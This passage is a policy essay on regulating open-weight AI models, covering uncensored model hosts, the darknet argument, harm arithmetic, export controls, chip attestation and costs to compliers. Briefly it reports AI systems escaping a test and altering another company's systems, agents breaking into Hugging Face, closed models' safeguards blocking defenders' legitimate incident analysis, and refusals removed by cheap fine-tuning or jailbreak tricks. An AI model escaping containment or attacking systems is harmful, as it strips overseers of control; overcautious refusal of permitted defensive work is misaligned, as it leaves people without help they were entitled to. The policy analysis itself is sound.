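That barrier is lower for people who rent chips. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100, 13 chips cost $52 an hour, or about $1,250 a day. A hobbyist is unlikely to pay that for long, but a criminal group might. The cloud company renting out the chips could then close the group's account.

Most people who use a large open-weight model therefore reach it through a commercial host, which can run a filter, keep records and answer to a regulator. Some hosts instead promote uncensored models. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models. The company advertises several of them as uncensored and paid an outside developer to make one of those. A company like this is much easier to regulate than an anonymous person with a laptop. But other users had already repackaged the commissioned model 73 times,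 and action against the company wouldn't affect those copies.

Nobody knows how many people run altered models themselves. Download counts are a poor guide, since one person's software may fetch the same file many times. The 181 "nudify" sites drew over 40 million visitors a month, which suggests that many people who want sexual images prefer a website to installing software. The operators of those sites are hosts, as are people who offer an altered model through a chat app. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention Telegram and let people with no technical skill use such models.

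### The gap, and what runs on a laptop

People can run small models without a host. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that people can now alter models on a laptop costing about $400. 10a Labs found that 41% of the models and copies in its survey had between three and eight billion weights, the range that suits home computers best. These models are weaker than the leading ones but still useful. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model of this size from Alibaba, correctly answered 59% of the questions on a difficult exam covering many subjects.

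Larger open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, and the International AI Safety Report puts it at less than a year. A 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and researchers say their spread is closing the gap between China and the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, argues that the popularity of the Chinese models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

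A filter on a closed model therefore mainly delays access to its abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If open-weight models take 6 to 12 months to catch up, they would match it between October 2026 and April 2027, although that lag was measured on general tests and may be different for a specialised skill such as hacking. Software companies can use the delay to find and fix flaws first. According to NPR, security researchers say that defenders with the best closed models may still have an advantage over attackers with open ones.

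The delay doesn't help with the neighbour's picture, because the image models that can make it are already public and run on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

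## How much does a requirement achieve when some people evade it?

A filter on a hosted image service has no effect on a model that people already run at home. Film studios had the same problem with copied films. The best-known explanation of it is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, which itself sold copy-protection software.

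By "darknet" they meant all the ways people pass on copies without permission, from lending discs to sharing files online. They assumed three things:

1. Some users will get hold of any widely distributed file in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

They concluded that one person who defeats a protection can supply copies to everyone else, however well the protection works on other people's devices. They also considered a law requiring every player and computer to look for a hidden mark and refuse unlicensed copies, and called such schemes "doomed to failure". If the detector is a program, the device's owner can replace it. If it is in hardware, attackers will extract its secret key, and the detector will stop working years before the owner wants a new device.

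### Does the darknet argument apply to AI?

Anyone can copy an open-weight model without defeating a protection, because the developer publishes the file. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to mass-market products and excluded industrial and military secrets, so it doesn't cover hosted models, whose weights are secret.

People have made 13 million downloads of models altered with a single program, so they clearly want copies. Connection speed is no obstacle, since at 100 megabits a second, a small model of four gigabytes downloads in about five minutes and a trillion-weight model of 1,000 gigabytes in about 22 hours.

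But any cheap device can play a film, while a trillion-weight model needs at least seven data-centre chips to run. The darknet argument therefore applies almost unchanged to small models, but less to the largest ones, whose users mostly rent chips from companies that can ask who they are.

Biddle and colleagues also thought the law could do a good deal to limit sharing. Courts had shut down Napster, a music-sharing service that was an easy target because it relied on a central index. The researchers expected sharing to retreat into groups of friends, and wrote that even weak protections would be highly effective if those groups stayed isolated. They doubted the groups would, because a few enthusiasts belong to several and carry popular files between them. Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a central index of AI models, and it is subject to court orders. It has also had enthusiasts who spread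 files, such as the account that republished 936 altered models.

### Harm that grows with use

How much evasion matters depends on the kind of harm. Each sexual image of a real person harms that person, so halving the number of images roughly halves the harm. A requirement reduces this kind of harm by:

share of use on compliant systems × share blocked × share of blocked people who don't switch to another tool

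Suppose people try to make 1,000 such images. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic:

- 900 requests go to services with the required filter and 100 go elsewhere.
- The filter blocks 95% of the 900, which is 855.
- One in five of the people it blocks finds another tool, so 171 images get made anyway and 684 don't.

The reduction is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68%. Changing one or two of the numbers shows what matters most:

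| Case | On compliant systems | Blocked | Don't switch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 95% | 80% | 68% |
| Better filter | 90% | 99% | 80% | 71% |
| Better filter, but wrongful blocks drive people away | 80% | 99% | 80% | 63% |
| Half of the blocked people switch | 90% | 95% | 50% | 43% |
| Half of all use is on non-compliant systems | 50% | 95% | 80% | 38% |

Improving an already good filter achieves little, and can push users to non-compliant tools if it makes the service more annoying. Biddle and colleagues warned film and music companies in 2002 that a legal product has to compete with the darknet on convenience and cost. A regulator would usually gain more by making non-compliant tools harder to find.

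Nobody has measured these shares for sexual images. The popularity of "nudify" sites suggests that well under 90% of this use happens on compliant services, though closing those sites would raise the share.

### Harm from a single success

Some harms, such as the release of a dangerous virus, take only one successful attempt, so a filter that stops 19 groups is little help if a twentieth succeeds. If 20 groups each make an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

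A requirement that cuts the number of attempts by about two-thirds, as in the image example, would leave six of the 20. The chance of at least one success would still be 47%. If all 20 attempts went ahead, each group's chance of success would have to fall from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 400 to bring the chance of at least one success below 5%.

Some of this risk would exist without AI. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) says the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motive when it tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, but used the wrong strain. A capable model might have corrected the mistake. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that would-be attackers also lack hands-on skill, laboratories and materials, which a model's text doesn't supply. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of success without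 AI and 10% with it, a requirement that nobody evaded would lower the chance that at least one succeeds only from 88% to 64%.

#### Are the attempts independent?

Probably not, and dependence can push the figure either way:

- All the groups may face the same obstacle. Suppose there is an even chance that the task is hard, so that each group has a 1% chance, or easy, so that each has 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 58%.
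- Groups may learn from one another. If each failure raises the next group's chance by one percentage point, the chance of at least one success rises to 99%.
- Separate attempts may come from the same people. In January 2026, police and the FBI raided an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house. According to The Counterfactual, the person behind it had also run one found in California three years earlier. Catching one person can stop several attempts.

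The 88% is therefore not a forecast. The comparison with images still holds in most of these cases, because stopping two-thirds of attempts removes two-thirds of a harm that adds up, but usually less than two-thirds of the risk that somebody succeeds at least once. The difference nearly disappears when that risk is already small. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, cutting attempts from 20 to six lowers the overall risk from 2% to 0.6%, about the same proportional drop as in the attempts.

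### Regulating hosts and download sites

Many proposals aim at the companies between the developer and the user. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls a ban on all open models a terrible idea but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. People mostly get such models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud machines, and American law can reach both. MacCarthy expects ordinary users to find banned models about as attractive as other things sold on criminal websites.

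The usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the journalist Tony Peng, is that a ban would stop law-abiding companies while criminals abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people ignore the law. This is a good answer for harms that grow with use, because keeping casual users away from a tool prevents most of its damage, but it is weaker for a biological attack, where the main concern is the person who ignores the law. MacCarthy admits that the real gap is companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperation with China.

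Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours relying on the firms that provide access to models, since they are often best placed to detect abuse. It opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims and burden everyone else. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, but not once anyone can download the weights.

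### Restricting the most dangerous releases

A government could also stop a dangerous model's weights from becoming public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system in which developers publish the weights of more capable models only after showing that they can manage the risks. At present, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. For biological AI tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests checking whether users are legitimate and matching the checks to the tool's risk. It also recommends that research funders offer cheap hosting to developers who run such checks.

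Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a similar position in July 2026. He opposes banning open models, partly because the people most likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. But he wants to require testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to exempt weaker ones. He says testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

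*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies, made the opposing case three days earlier. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that the number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 within two weeks. OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, and ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions". They argue that open models let companies avoid dependence on one supplier and let many researchers look for flaws. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and leave the technology in a few hands.

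Both sides have money at stake, since open models create demand for Nvidia's chips and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Another objection is that other countries would fill the gap. An article on Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's. Chinese developers already account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, against 36.5% for American developers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

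American courts might also object on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In the DeCSS case, the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but still let a judge order its removal, because the order was aimed at what the code did.

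The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model under any circumstances and prevent catastrophic misuse. That seems right for harms that a single successful misuse can cause. But when harm grows with the amount of use, a law could allow every release and still prevent much of the damage by regulating the services that host models.

#### The August 2026 decision

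On 4 August 2026 White House officials told leading AI companies that the government's new safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The tests are voluntary and follow from an executive order President Trump signed in June. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

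MacCarthy objects that exempting open-weight models from the review ignores what the models can do. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and that model could then skip the review because anyone can download it. Since nobody can recall published weights, testing before release matters more for these models than for hosted ones.

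The policy hadn't changed by late November, when a White House official described "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

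#### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against Chinese companies that copy their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that Congress grant this protection to developers that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, releasing each one only after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

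The institute mainly argues that people will use open models anyway, so they should have better ones. It cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models may be both strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish.

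Stronger refusals would help businesses that run a model as published, but they would do little against people who alter it, since removing the refusals takes minutes whichever country the model comes from. The independent evaluation is the proposal's only real safeguard against those people, so the proposal depends on the same kind of testing that Amodei wants.

### Requiring approved hardware

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk to places where nobody can monitor it, as people switch to unofficial tools, foreign hosts or smuggled chips. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

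These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total harm. In the image example, if each of the 171 people who switched made three images instead of one, the reduction would fall from 68% to 34%. They would each have to make more than five for the total to rise. An uncensored program on a home computer could well encourage people to make more images, but nobody has measured whether it does.

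Gomes adds that restricting open weights misses part of the problem, because some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models too. In a 2024 experiment, researchers undid an OpenAI model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's service, for under 20 cents. But a host can inspect the examples and close the account, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

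Gomes would let model weights circulate and put the safeguards in the hardware. Chips would attest to what they run and limit computing power for unapproved work, and an international body similar to the nuclear inspection agency would oversee the system. Gomes thinks this would especially help poorer countries, which can't train their own leading models and depend on open ones.

The darknet argument is weaker against the proposal than against a software rule, because people can't download a chip. Data-centre operators can also install updates regularly, which Biddle and colleagues thought impractical for the public's hardware. But the proposal has the same weaknesses as other chip controls, since the strongest designs have no working prototype and wouldn't cover ordinary graphics cards.

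### Accepting the leak and defending the targets

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, governments can concentrate on making attacks fail. The Wilson Center points to controls on buying equipment, checks by companies that make DNA to order, and systems that detect outbreaks. These measures also work against people who never use AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses hope that closed models, if developers can make them safe, would help people prepare before dangerous open models catch up. The time to prepare may be shrinking. The Manhattan Institute cites a UK government finding that the best Chinese open models trail closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

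Defenders also need good models, and the industry letter's signatories argue that open ones help them. An incident that same month supports their argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

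Amodei doubts that this advantage extends to biology, where an attacker might quickly make a virus from widely available materials while vaccines and treatments take years. The difference seems real, since software companies can send a fix to every customer within hours and nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Its importance depends on how much a model helps with the laboratory work, which tests before release could partly measure.

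Defending the target doesn't work for a woman whose neighbour wants to use AI to make a fake naked picture of her. Her photograph is probably online already, and she can't protect it the way a company can patch vulnerable software.

### Costs to people who comply

Hugging Face's staff lost time because a filter couldn't distinguish them from attackers. Most wrongful blocks do less harm than that, but there are far more of them. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, the filter stopped 95 forbidden requests and wrongly blocked about 10,000 others. If one in five of the people it rightly stopped switched to another tool, it would prevent only 76 forbidden pictures a day, with about 130 wrongful blocks for each picture prevented. A second check reduces that number to between one and two.

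Surveillance also falls mostly on people who comply. The logs that help a host spot abuse contain ordinary customers' medical questions and business plans, but the host has no record of someone running an altered model at home.

Lawmakers may then extend the rules to the tools people use for evasion. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes this pressure in the case of laws that require websites to check users' ages. People get around the checks with VPNs, which route traffic through another computer, or with Tor, a network for browsing anonymously. Some lawmakers are already discussing VPN bans, although companies commonly use VPNs for remote work. Lawmakers may next be tempted to stop people from installing open-source software. A filter requirement for AI could lead to similar restrictions, since the obvious way to evade it is to use an open-source program such as llama.cpp.

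#### Small makers

Many compliance costs are fixed. An audit that costs $500,000 a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 25% at a start-up earning $2 million. According to AI Central, a group representing 179 start-ups wrote to the White House in July 2026 that the start-ups depend on foreign open-weight models because closed models cost too much. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, told Reuters that a crackdown would hurt small companies trying to compete with established ones.

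The usual solution is to exempt small developers, as Amodei proposes. This makes sense for catastrophic risks if only large, expensive models create them. It doesn't work for sexual images, because a small model can make them. Exempting small developers would leave out the tools that people switch to, but including those developers would put the heaviest burden on volunteers and start-ups.

#### Safety researchers

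Outsiders need to test whether the required safeguards work, which means trying to break them. In 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections to study bias and other harmful output in generative AI. The existing exemption for security research covers security flaws, which may not include a model's racist answers.

The Office's main reason was that the obstacle was companies' terms of service. That fits hosted models, where a company can close a tester's account, but it would apply less well if a law required locked filters on customers' own machines. Researchers would then have to break a lock to see how the filter behaved, and section 1201 might forbid it. That could depend on whether the lock protects something copyrighted, such as the serving software, since the weights themselves may not be. Few researchers can afford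 to find out in court, and Edward Felten's team withdrew its paper on music watermarks because of a letter warning of legal action.

The Office reconsiders exemptions every three years, and the next set is due in October 2027. Even a favourable decision would only let people bypass a protection, not supply others with the tools to do it. A researcher could test a filter but might break the law by publishing the program that defeated it, and other researchers would need that program to check the result. Congress could avoid this by protecting testers in any law that requires the filters, from liability under both section 1201 and companies' terms of service.
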